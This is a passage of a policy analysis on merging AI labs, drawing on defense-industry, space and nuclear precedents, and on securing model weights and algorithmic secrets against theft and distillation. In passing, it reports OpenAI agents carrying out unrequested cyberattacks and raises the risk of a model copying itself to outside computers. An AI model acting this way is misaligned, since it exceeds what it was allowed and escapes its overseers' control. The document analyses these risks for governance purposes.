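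It is impossible to say whether ULA delivered the promised savings. ULA had lost most of its commercial customers and engine prices were rising, and two struggling companies might have charged even more. But costs rose even though one company owned both rockets and the government was the dominant buyer. This is a reason not to rely too heavily on Carril and Duggan's explanation, though it is a single case and their data end in 2001.

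Competition came from outside the established industry. SpaceX had developed its Falcon 9 rocket with help from NASA, which wanted a cheaper way to send cargo to the space station. In April 2014 SpaceX sued the Air Force for ordering 36 rocket cores from ULA without letting anyone else bid. Russia had just annexed Crimea, and the Atlas V used a Russian engine, so half of the Pentagon's backup arrangement depended on a hostile government. SpaceX dropped the suit in January 2015, and the Air Force certified the Falcon 9 for military launches that May.

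In April 2016 SpaceX won the first competition, to launch a navigation satellite for $82.7 million. ULA did not bid. An Air Force general said the price was about 40 percent less than the service had been paying. That somewhat overstates the gap, because ULA's older prices included services that SpaceX did not have to provide. ULA cut jobs and managers, and by the end of the year it was advertising the Atlas V from $109 million, about a third less than a few years earlier. ULA's owners and main customer had not changed, so the new competitor is the most likely reason for the price cut. By contrast, Congress had shielded NASA's Space Launch System from any such competition.

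The Pentagon then tried to keep two suppliers. In 2020 it gave ULA about 60 percent of the next group of launches and SpaceX the rest. ULA's new rocket, Vulcan, was years late, and the Space Force moved several navigation satellites to SpaceX. In April 2025 SpaceX won 28 of the next 54 missions, ULA won 19, and Blue Origin won 7. SpaceX's missions were worth $5.9 billion and ULA's $5.4 billion. In February 2026 one of Vulcan's boosters malfunctioned, as another had in 2024, and the Space Force stopped using the rocket while engineers investigated.

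The monopoly had ended, but the government now depended heavily on SpaceX. In June 2025, during a public quarrel with President Trump, SpaceX's owner, Elon Musk, threatened to retire the capsule that carries NASA's astronauts, then withdrew the threat within hours. A second supplier protects a buyer only if its product works when the buyer needs it.

### Lobbyists, former officials and newcomers

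The clearest example of political capture in this industry is the case of Darleen Druyun, a senior Air Force purchasing official. In the early 2000s she negotiated a plan to lease about 100 refueling aircraft from Boeing while seeking a job there. Boeing had already hired her daughter and future son-in-law. Druyun admitted agreeing to a higher price than she thought appropriate, partly as a "parting gift" to the company. She and Boeing's former finance chief went to prison in 2005. The next year Boeing paid $615 million to settle this case and the one over Lockheed Martin's rocket documents.

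Congress canceled the Air Force's plan to lease tankers from Boeing. When the Air Force held a competition instead, Boeing competed against Airbus, because it had bought McDonnell Douglas, the only other American maker of large airliners, in 1997. Boeing won in 2011 with a fixed-price bid and has since lost more than $7 billion on the contract. A foreign company thus provided the competition that the remaining American companies could not.

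Most movement of staff between the Pentagon and its suppliers is legal. Federal auditors found that in 2019 the 14 largest contractors employed 1,718 people who had recently been senior or purchasing officials at the Pentagon. Contractors have good reasons to hire them, because they know how weapons work and what the military needs. But an official hoping for such a job may hesitate to be hard on a future employer, and consolidation leaves fewer future employers. The industry also spends more than $100 million a year on lobbying. None of this proves that the mergers increased the industry's influence. Eisenhower warned about its power in 1961, when it had many more companies, and in 1993 executives persuaded the Pentagon to pay for mergers before most of them had taken place.

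The government can still put pressure on its suppliers. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to identify contractors that were behind on their work while buying back their own shares, and to seek limits on such buybacks in future contracts.

Some newcomers have entered the market, often after a fight. Palantir, a software company, sued the Army in 2016 for planning to develop a new intelligence system without properly considering commercial products, and won. In April 2024 the Air Force chose Anduril, a weapons start-up founded in 2017, and General Atomics, an established drone maker, to build its first drones designed to fly alongside fighters. They beat Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman.

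The Army has since begun buying from these newcomers on a large scale. In August 2025 it combined 75 contracts for Palantir's software into one agreement worth up to $10 billion, and in March 2026 it signed a similar agreement with Anduril worth up to $20 billion. Buying this way gets the Army discounts and saves paperwork, but gives each office less reason to look for another supplier.

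## Proposals to merge AI labs and the history they cite, 2023 to 2026

Proposals to pool AI development mostly cite famous public projects rather than mergers between competitors. One of the earliest examples cited was CERN, the physics laboratory. In October 2023 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, told the Guardian that he would eventually like to see a similar international center for AI safety research. By early 2025 he was calling for one that would work on AGI itself, and for an agency to watch for unsafe projects elsewhere. The 2023 proposal would have pooled some research but kept the labs separate, much as SEMATECH did with chipmakers. The 2025 proposal could mean merging them. Member governments would presumably own either center, as they own CERN.

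CERN is a good precedent for shared safety research but a poor one for merging AI labs. Twelve European governments founded it in 1954 because large accelerators cost more than any one of them wanted to spend. Most of the physicists who use it work for universities and had no products or customers to give up. CERN's founding treaty rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public. A merged AI project that followed the same rules would have to publish its algorithmic secrets, making them available even to countries its members wanted to stay ahead of.

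### Two national projects proposed in 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of a government project in *Situational Awareness*, an essay series from June 2024. He expected the US government to step in by 2027 or 2028, because he did not believe a startup could handle superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person). He thought the labs might then merge more or less voluntarily into a national effort, perhaps through a joint venture with cloud companies and the government, and their leading researchers would move to a secure site. The companies could remain privately owned, as Lockheed Martin is while working for the Pentagon, but the national-security agencies would in effect be in charge.

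Aschenbrenner models his proposal on the Manhattan Project. The comparison fits in one respect, because General Groves also relied on private companies to build and run his plants. But DuPont never wanted to stay in the bomb business, whereas a frontier lab would be handing over its main product. Aschenbrenner also wanted close allies to take part, and compared this to Roosevelt and Churchill's secret 1943 agreement. The cooperation under that agreement ended with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

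In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" that resembled the wartime project mainly in name. The commission wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and wanted the Pentagon to give the work its highest priority for scarce supplies. It did not ask the companies to merge or sell themselves to the government. Apollo is a closer match, since NASA also paid separate firms to reach a goal the government had set.

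The commission did borrow the idea of a race from the Manhattan Project. An opinion piece in Common Dreams objects that the danger of a German bomb had largely passed by the time the project was fully under way, and that wartime secrecy suppressed the scientists who had doubts. China is clearly developing advanced AI, but the United States could still misjudge how close its rival is, as it did with Germany, and take unnecessary risks.

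### Would a single project slow the race?

In December 2024 Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson published an analysis for Forethought, a research organization, of what would change if all Western AGI development took place in one project closely tied to the US government. They used no historical precedent. Competing labs have a reason to release a model before a rival does, even if it needs more safety testing. A merger would remove most of that pressure, though teams inside the project might still compete. But regulation could also reduce the pressure without a merger, and competition has some good effects on safety, since rival labs look for flaws in each other's models and publish safety research to appear more responsible.

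The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. A merged project could train larger models by combining the labs' compute, which might lengthen the American lead. A longer lead would give the project more time to slow down later, when its models became dangerous, so going faster at first could reduce racing overall. This works only if China doesn't respond by pooling its own labs and neither bureaucracy nor a shortage of new ideas slows the project. It also assumes that the project's leaders would use the extra time. If Congress had funded the project to beat China, pausing it would be politically difficult however large the lead.

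Hadshar and Davidson thought that careful design could limit the harm from having a single project, for example by letting many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them. They worried that the government could later withdraw this permission, whereas a lab with competitors has to keep selling good models to survive. They were very uncertain about their conclusion against merging, but more confident that nobody should feel sure a merger would be good.

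In a 2025 report, Hastings-Woodhouse took no position on whether to merge the labs but asked how to make a government project safer if one existed. One advantage of such a project would be a single set of rules on when to stop, which no competitor could undercut. Any technical employee could briefly halt a training run, and longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. Before each major stage, such as starting to train a model or giving it access to new systems, the developers would have to present a safety case, meaning a structured argument with evidence that the next step was safe. A supermajority of a board of technical experts would then have to approve the stage.

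The precedents here are individual procedures. Toyota lets anyone on a production line stop it by pulling a cord. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has panels that review technical objections from its staff. In 1959, American intelligence agencies set up a message system that cut the time urgent warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Each comparison depends on a single similarity, so it is easier to defend than a comparison with the whole Manhattan Project. Apollo also suggests that the procedures address a real problem, since criticism of North American became milder as it moved up through NASA before the 1967 fire.

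The board is the least certain part of the design. A board of AI experts who believed in the project could become advocates for it, as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did for the atomic program.

### Apollo and a satellite network

In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) accepted the idea of a huge national program but wanted it modeled on the Apollo program. Craig Martell had been the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, and Matt Chessen was a fellow at RAND, a policy research organization. They argued that a secret military project would make the public distrust AI and push China into a more dangerous race. Their program would be civilian and open, and would pay for safety research, power stations, shared data, education, and technical approaches that companies were neglecting. They estimated that spending on the scale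 of Apollo or the Manhattan Project would be about $100 billion a year today.

Apollo is a good precedent for this plan's structure, since the labs would remain separate private companies, as Apollo's contractors did. It fits the plan's purpose less well, because Chessen and Martell mainly want AI to spread through the whole economy, while Apollo served one government customer that wanted to reach the Moon. They credit Apollo with technological spin-offs and with preparing the way for commercial spaceflight. But Kantor and Whalley found almost no such spillovers in manufacturing, and NASA did more for commercial launch decades later, when it paid competing companies fixed prices. Those later contracts might be a better model than Apollo for a program to spread AI.

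Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* based its proposal on Intelsat, which a group of mostly Western countries founded in 1964 to run a worldwide network of communications satellites. The nine founding members of the proposed "Intelsat for AGI" would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, and four countries important to chipmaking (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). They would invest in the project, hire one or more companies to do the work, and ban large training runs elsewhere unless the project approved them. Half the compute would be in the United States. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights and have access to switches that could shut down the data centers.

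The United States would own 52 percent and the other founders 15 percent between them. Countries that followed the rules would share another 10 percent, and the remaining 23 percent would go on sale to other countries and to companies, though companies would get no votes. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as which lab to hire or when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. The United States could block any of these, but so could any four of the nine founders, which would give the smaller founders much more power than their shares alone would.

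Intelsat is a good precedent for this way of dividing control. An American company, Comsat, started with about 61 percent of Intelsat and managed the network, and other countries joined anyway. Those countries had some leverage because an international telephone call needs a ground station at each end. An AI model works without a foreign partner, so the proposal relies instead on the chipmaking countries' ability to withhold equipment and on the threat that America's allies might build a competitor, an "Airbus for AGI".

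Intelsat is a much weaker guide to what would happen to the labs. It bought satellites from manufacturers and did not have to absorb existing satellite operators. Under the AI version, a lab that failed to win the contract could no longer train frontier models, so its best researchers would have little reason to stay. The project would also find it hard to replace the winner, just as NASA found it hard to replace North American after the fire. Intelsat also lost its protected position when the United States began allowing private competitors in the mid-1980s, and it became a private company in 2001. The Forethought proposal's author has since become more hesitant about it, partly because ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to make AI safe.

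### The Genesis Mission

In November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission and compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The order required the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers and scientific data in a single platform. Researchers would use it to train AI models for science, and AI agents would help them plan and run experiments. The following month, 24 organizations, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, agreed to work with the department. The mission mostly combined equipment and data that the government already had, and these organizations kept their own models, owners and customers.

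The name had some basis in history, since the department's laboratories include Los Alamos and Oak Ridge. It also conveyed urgency. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, had already called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, as Gibbons recounts, and Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* quotes a department post calling AI "the next Manhattan Project". The wartime project is a poor precedent for the mission's form, because Groves had one product to deliver and could command everyone who worked on it, while the Genesis Mission offers shared tools to scientists in many fields.

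### Agreeing to go slower

The proposals of autumn 2026 started with the labs themselves. On September 12 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI was speeding up the development of its own successors, and a group of OpenAI's agents had recently carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He proposed three steps:

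- Each lab would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, as banks do with some government supervisors. Anthropic committed to this at once.
- Labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from their governments.
- Democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

This plan would pool little beyond decisions about speed, and the labs would keep their own compute, weights, staff and shareholders. Bank supervision is a reasonable precedent for the first step, although bank supervisors have legal powers that an invited evaluator lacks. The five historical cases offer little precedent for the second step, because they were all attempts to build something sooner or more cheaply, whereas slowing down together gives each participant a reason to cheat.

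Three days later OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. Hassabis had proposed one in July, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that oversees American stockbrokers. It would test the most powerful models before release, and the industry would provide most of its funding, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). By October the planned body was called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and was due to start in late 2026 or early 2027. The three companies still disagreed about whether it should run tests itself or leave them to others, according to 龙's *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”*.

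SEMATECH is a mildly encouraging precedent for this plan, since its rival members agreed on common tests. FINRA is a limited precedent because brokers who deal with the public generally have to join it, and a federal agency approves its rules. An AI body without similar backing could not stop a lab from leaving after a bad test result.

### The antitrust dispute

Competitors who agree to limit what they produce may be breaking the Sherman Act, the main American law against collusion. Amodei wanted the government to issue a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered that the labs did not need to wait for one. The 1984 law that protected SEMATECH was written for joint research, so it does not settle whether the labs need a waiver.

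Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, had already introduced a bill in July to protect some safety cooperation between labs, and Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported an attempt to attach an exemption to annual defense legislation. The administration was much less willing to grant an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that asked for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, because the regulation could keep new competitors out. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, also quotes Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian lab Cohere and called the plan "a cartel by another name". In October the administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's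 *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

On September 18, within a week of Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in federal court in California. They claimed that the companies had agreed to slow down and that subscribers would therefore get less for their money. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that most of the alleged coordination took place on September 12, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's proposals. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint relies on those public statements. The plaintiffs may struggle to prove that a deal existed, because agreeing in public that slower would be better is not a contract to slow down. The plaintiffs do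 not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

Some lawyers think the labs can do a lot of joint safety work without a new law. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, describes several existing routes that offer different degrees of protection. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, pointed out that airlines already share safety information and that the Obama administration had approved information sharing to defend against cyberattacks. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal*, argue that a state could authorize such cooperation, because federal antitrust law generally does not apply to arrangements that a state clearly approves and actively supervises. Under these routes,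 sharing a report about a dangerous model is much easier to defend than agreeing to delay the next model.

A full merger would raise the same legal problem in a different form. The merged company could slow down whenever it liked, because its decision would not be an agreement between competitors. But regulators would first have to allow the largest AI companies in the West to combine. They might do so if another part of the government supported the merger strongly enough, as the Pentagon did with United Launch Alliance.

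### Altman's three endgames

In October 2026 Altman described three possible outcomes to OpenAI's staff, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. In the first, an organization like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, would enforce safety standards on all frontier developers. The second, which Altman called the "Demis plan", was Hassabis's CERN proposal, in which the main labs would merge or send their work through a single international organization that supplied models to participating countries. In the third, the "Eliezer plan", named after the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, one company's AI would learn to improve itself, and the company would use the resulting wealth to deprive everyone else of compute, or "melt everyone else's GPUs" (the chips that run AI).

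Altman preferred the first and called the third "terrible", according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026). He also told staff that OpenAI would have to decide within a year which path to support, and that it must not fall behind in the meantime. He made these remarks at an internal meeting and unnamed sources disclosed them, so they show that a merger was under discussion at OpenAI but not that the company wanted one.

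Of the three endgames, inspectors would leave the labs separate, the Demis plan would combine them by agreement, and the Eliezer plan would leave one lab standing without a merger, an outcome that none of the five cases resembles. Altman's later proposal was closer to the inspectors endgame. On November 30 he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called on labs to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards in place before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). That month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked for legislation that would include speed limits and embedded evaluators. By then Altman and Amodei were both proposing rules for separate companies.

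### Objections to the history and to the motives

Gibbons accepts part of the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of a frontier lab can release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. In both cases one person has too much responsibility. But a government does not release its nuclear weapons for the public to use and adapt, so the comparison misses much of how AI could cause harm. The point about responsibility counts against a merger because, unless the new organization had strong checks on its leader, it would replace several such people with one.

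The historian Adam Tooze argues more broadly in *Against historic normalization* (2026) that people who are frightened of the future choose historical comparisons with reassuring endings, often without noticing. The West won the Cold War, and the nuclear arms race did not end in nuclear war. The proposals for AI do lean toward this kind of history, and none is named after a failure such as ICL or the N-1 rocket.

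Critics of the autumn plans were more concerned with who would benefit. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Amodei gives them some support by writing in his own essay that coordination would let companies slow down "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A company can benefit from an agreement that also makes the public safer, so the motive alone does not settle whether the agreement is a good idea, but it is a good reason to let outsiders write the rules. SEMATECH's dues kept many small chipmakers out, and an AI standards body financed by the largest labs could also exclude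 companies like Cohere.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, trusts governments with this kind of power even less than he trusts companies. In a 2023 study of existential risk and AI governance, he argued that hostile states would evade a worldwide system of control, and that any authority strong enough to enforce one would itself be dangerous. The Atomic Energy Commission's conflict between promoting and regulating reactors gives his argument some support. Thierer prefers flexible rules and correcting problems as they appear. That approach works well for most products, but much less well if the first serious failure is irreversible.

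By contrast, Ackerman wants the government to own the AI companies. The antitrust dispute makes the case for this clearer. Private labs have shareholders who want growth, and any agreement between them to slow down invites a lawsuit. A public owner could order all of them to slow down, and the profits would go to taxpayers. The government could also keep them competing, as it did with Los Alamos and Livermore, which are a closer precedent for public ownership than the Manhattan Project is. But the government founded both laboratories, whereas it would have to buy the AI companies and then decide what to do about their customers abroad. Researchers who lost the government's trust would also have no rival frontier lab in the country to join, the same problem weapons scientists had when they lost their clearances.

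## How guarding AI secrets differs from guarding the bomb

Ackerman's publicly owned labs and Aschenbrenner's merged one would both hold secrets that foreign governments badly want. Supporters of a merger argue that one project would be easier to defend than several. Whether they are right depends on what a thief is after, because a lab can lose its model weights, algorithmic secrets, compute, or control over who uses its models, each in a different way.

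### What a rival could take

The weights of a frontier model fill terabytes of storage, so a thief has to move a very large file unnoticed. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) treats that size as an advantage for the defender, because a lab can keep the weights on a few servers and limit how fast data leaves them. But nobody can undo a successful copy. RAND cites leaks of models from Meta and the French company Mistral, at least one of which was among the leading models when it leaked. Unlike a bomb design, a powerful enough model might also copy itself to outside computers, a risk that Hastings-Woodhouse thinks could arise before training is complete.

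Algorithmic secrets are much harder to keep in one place because they exist in code, documents, chat messages and researchers' memories. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up to the RAND report on weights, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted 20 experts and identified 44 ways to steal such secrets. Some of the most valuable ideas are the simplest to explain. The experts thought even the mechanism behind the transformer, the design most language models use, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. They rated spying through people as highly feasible for attackers at every level of skill.

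A rival can deprive a lab of compute by sabotaging its data center or breaking in to run its own programs there, or it can match the lab's compute by getting similar chips elsewhere. Access to a running model is easier to get, because the labs sell it. A customer never sees the weights, but can record the model's answers and use them to train another model, a technique called distillation.

### Copied weights and copied blueprints

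The Soviet Union still had to build reactors and plants before it could use the bomb design its spies had stolen. Someone who steals model weights can skip the equivalent step. According to RAND, the thief needs only the model's architecture (its structure before training) and enough chips to run the model. The thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

Running a model also costs far less than training one. RAND cites a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and estimates that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process. At that price, $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. Stealing a model's weights is therefore more like stealing a bomb's plutonium than its blueprints, except that the owner still has the weights and the thief can copy them.

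Stolen algorithmic secrets are like stolen drawings of a bomb, because the thief still needs chips, data and skilled engineers to turn a training method into a model. But a good method can improve every model the thief trains afterward, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some methods more valuable than any single set of weights.

Can scarce chips do the job that uranium and plutonium plants once did? For training, they partly can. Advanced chips are expensive, few companies can make them, and the United States restricts their export to China. The trouble is that better methods can make up for having fewer chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023 the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If that rate still holds, stolen methods that are *m* months ahead of the thief's own multiply the value of the thief's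 chips by:

2^(*m*/8)

If a country stole methods a year ahead of its own, each of its chips would be as useful as about 2.8 chips were before, so a country with a third of its rival's chips could almost catch up. A country with a tenth of the chips would need methods about 27 months ahead. These estimates probably overstate the benefit of theft, because some methods work well only on particular hardware or with a lot of compute, and the country would have discovered others anyway.

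A shortage of chips is a weaker barrier to using a model that someone else has trained, because it limits how many copies the thief can run. A country with few chips could still give a stolen model to its hackers or weapons scientists, even if it could not offer it to every business. Chips are also ordinary commercial goods that people can rent remotely, unlike the Hanford reactors that made plutonium for the bomb.

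However, stolen weights go out of date faster than stolen bomb designs did. The Soviet Union's copy of a 1945 American bomb was still a formidable weapon in 1949. Training compute for frontier models has grown about fivefold a year, and methods have improved as well, so a thief who cannot train a successor must soon steal again to keep up. A thief's shortage of chips therefore helps the leading country keep its lead over several years, but it does little to limit the damage in the months after a theft.

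### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and defined five levels of security for model weights, based on the attackers each level should stop. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encryption where practical, more than a password to log in |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights only on servers, outside security tests |
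| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that makes weights hard to copy, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve at the time and expected it to require help from national-security agencies. The experts disagreed about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a determined superpower.

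The public knows little about which security level the labs have reached. In the undated talk *Security*, Thiergart said that no lab had stated its level publicly. Thiergart estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on SL4, but this is one specialist's guess. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had introduced stronger security for its most capable model, including limits on data leaving the systems that hold the weights. It did not claim that these measures would stop a state program aimed specifically at the company.

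*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn SL5, the highest security level, into requirements that AI data centers could follow. But *Securing AI from exfiltration*, an overview of the field, describes the labs' security teams as trying to improve protection without slowing development, which may not be possible at SL5.

SL5 is especially hard to reach for a model that is sold to the public. The weights have to be on computers that can answer customers' requests, while SL5 calls for almost complete isolation. RAND allows an exception for models in public use, but says that meeting SL5 with such a model would need more research. The Manhattan Project never faced this problem because it had no customers. A merged project could withhold its newest model from the public, but a single lab could do that too.

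### Would one project be safer?

Suppose three labs have equally good models, and each has a 10 percent chance of losing its weights in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one lab loses them is:

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27 percent

A rival needs to steal only one of the three models, so a merged project with a 20 percent risk of theft would be an improvement, even though that is twice the risk at any one of the separate labs.

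The answer is different for algorithmic secrets, because each lab knows things that the others do not. With the same probabilities, the three separate labs would lose an average of 0.3 labs' worth of secrets a year (3 × 0.1). A breach of the merged project could expose all three labs' methods, so its average loss would be 0.6 (3 × 0.2). These numbers are invented, but they show how the same merger could make the weights safer and the algorithmic secrets less safe. Strict internal divisions would reduce the risk to the secrets.

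The best argument for a merger is probably that it would involve the government. Intelligence agencies know more than any company about how foreign spies work, and a project close to the government could get their help more easily. Forethought replies that the government could provide the same protection to several labs, or require them to meet the same standard and let them work out how. The Pentagon already sets security rules for many separate contractors. The theft of F-35 data from a small Australian subcontractor shows how unevenly companies can apply those rules, but a merged project would also have suppliers and could face the same problem.

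A single project might also face less commercial pressure to cut corners on security. RAND's SL4 requires a security team that no other part of the company can force to compromise on security, and SL5 puts security ahead of keeping the service running. A project with no Western rival could accept those rules more easily. But if it were racing China, it would have another reason to put speed ahead of security, as General Groves did when he let scientists talk freely at Los Alamos.

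A merged project would start with the employees of every lab that joined it, and any of them could be a spy. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others considered that unnecessary or impractical. Software that lets researchers use a model without copying it would help protect the weights but would do much less to protect what researchers know.

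Organizations usually protect knowledge by compartmentalizing it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five security levels for algorithmic secrets, matching the five for weights. At the fourth, cryptographic barriers would keep a planted employee from reaching more than one area of research. At the fifth, nobody could work in more than one of the most secret areas, and staff might face travel limits and have to live on site. This would be stricter than Los Alamos, and it would undermine a major reason for merging, which is to let researchers combine the methods each lab has discovered. A looser project would benefit more from the merger but would be more exposed to a spy like Klaus Fuchs.

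A merged project would also attract more determined attacks, so Forethought concludes that a merger is more likely to stop weaker thieves than to stop China. Stopping weaker thieves matters most for dangers such as terrorism, where a group that could never break into a well-defended lab could do great harm with a model. It helps less if the main aim of a merger is to preserve an American lead. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that a central project with poor security could leave the country worse off than it is now.

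### What a merger would have prevented

A merger would clearly have prevented few, if any, of the known losses since 2023. The largest involved no theft of weights. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. According to the advisory, the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among developers, and used intermediaries called "transfer stations" to get around the labs' ban on users in China. When a lab blocked one route, their software automatically switched to another.

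Some of the advisory's details look wrong. It says DeepSeek used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but Anthropic and OpenAI released those two models later in 2025, well after R1 first came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. How much distillation matters is also uncertain. The advisory calls it the core of these companies' strategy, while Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's success with limited compute at least partly to algorithmic innovations, including distillation. In November 2026 Reuters quoted a US official who said Washington considered distillation the main reason for China's progress, and two people familiar with Chinese developers who called it one factor among several.

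A merged project that kept selling its models would still face distillation. It would see more of the pattern of requests, which the Chinese companies spread across several providers to avoid detection. But the agencies recommend that companies get the same view by sharing information, which does not require a merger. They also suggest giving suspected distillers subtly worse answers. A merged project might have to do this more carefully than a lab does now, since a customer misidentified as a distiller would have no other Western frontier model to turn to.

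The intrusion at Anthropic in October 2026 came through ordinary business software. Cathedral, a security startup, used AI agents to look for weaknesses under Anthropic's bug bounty program. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), drawing on the Washington Post, reports that Cathedral spent days attacking Anthropic's own software without success. It then turned to third-party sales and administrative tools and found a way in within 12 hours. According to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), Anthropic said it had noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it and cut off access the same day.

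Cathedral reached Anthropic staff messages about advanced models, where some algorithmic secrets are likely to be, but not the weights or code of Anthropic's AI systems. The same kind of leak happened at OpenAI in 2023, when an intruder got into its messaging system and learned details of its AI designs. Cathedral sells security tools, so it had a commercial reason to make the flaw sound serious, and Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated. A merged project would still need payroll and sales software. The remedy is to keep research discussions away from those systems, which Anthropic could do on its own.

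Outsiders also gained access to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted because it was so good at finding software flaws. They used information from a data breach and got in through a third party, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. Merging labs would not have removed that third party. A project that let fewer outside companies use its models would be safer from this kind of intrusion, but that depends on its access policy rather than on how many labs it absorbed.

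State counterintelligence might have made more difference to the insider cases. TechSpot reported that on October 9, 2026, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights. In 2024, prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing AI trade secrets, and The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* cites that case to argue for government help. Government background checks and monitoring might have caught such people sooner, although they failed to catch four spies at Los Alamos. RAND's SL3 already calls for regular searches for unauthorized devices where a lab keeps its weights, and any lab could also search its meeting rooms.

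Even perfect security would preserve a lead only until someone else built a similar model. Several Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models for anyone to download. The research group Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average, and in December 2026 the gap is still measured in months. By comparison, the American atomic monopoly lasted four years. The true gap in AI is wider than the gap between released models, because the leading American labs have stronger models they have not released.

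No Western merger could stop Chinese companies from publishing their models. If a merged project kept its best models from customers, it would prevent most distillation and probably lengthen its lead, but the public would have to use older Western models or Chinese ones.

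## How cost, speed and innovation differ in AI

Withholding a merged project's best models from customers would also cut off much of its income, because customers and investors pay for frontier AI. Taxpayers paid for the atomic bomb and the Moon landing, which had no other buyers. Private funding for AI weakens an old argument for a national project, that only a government could afford one.

### Who pays for AI

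Levin and Maas (2020) calculated in *Roadmap to a Roadmap* that 0.4 percent of American output, the share that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each took at their peak, came to about $80 billion a year. They thought an AI project on roughly that scale would be effectively beyond the means of the private sector. That argument looked sound at the time, because no AI lab had yet secured even a few billion dollars a year, and the computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 had cost only about $12 million.

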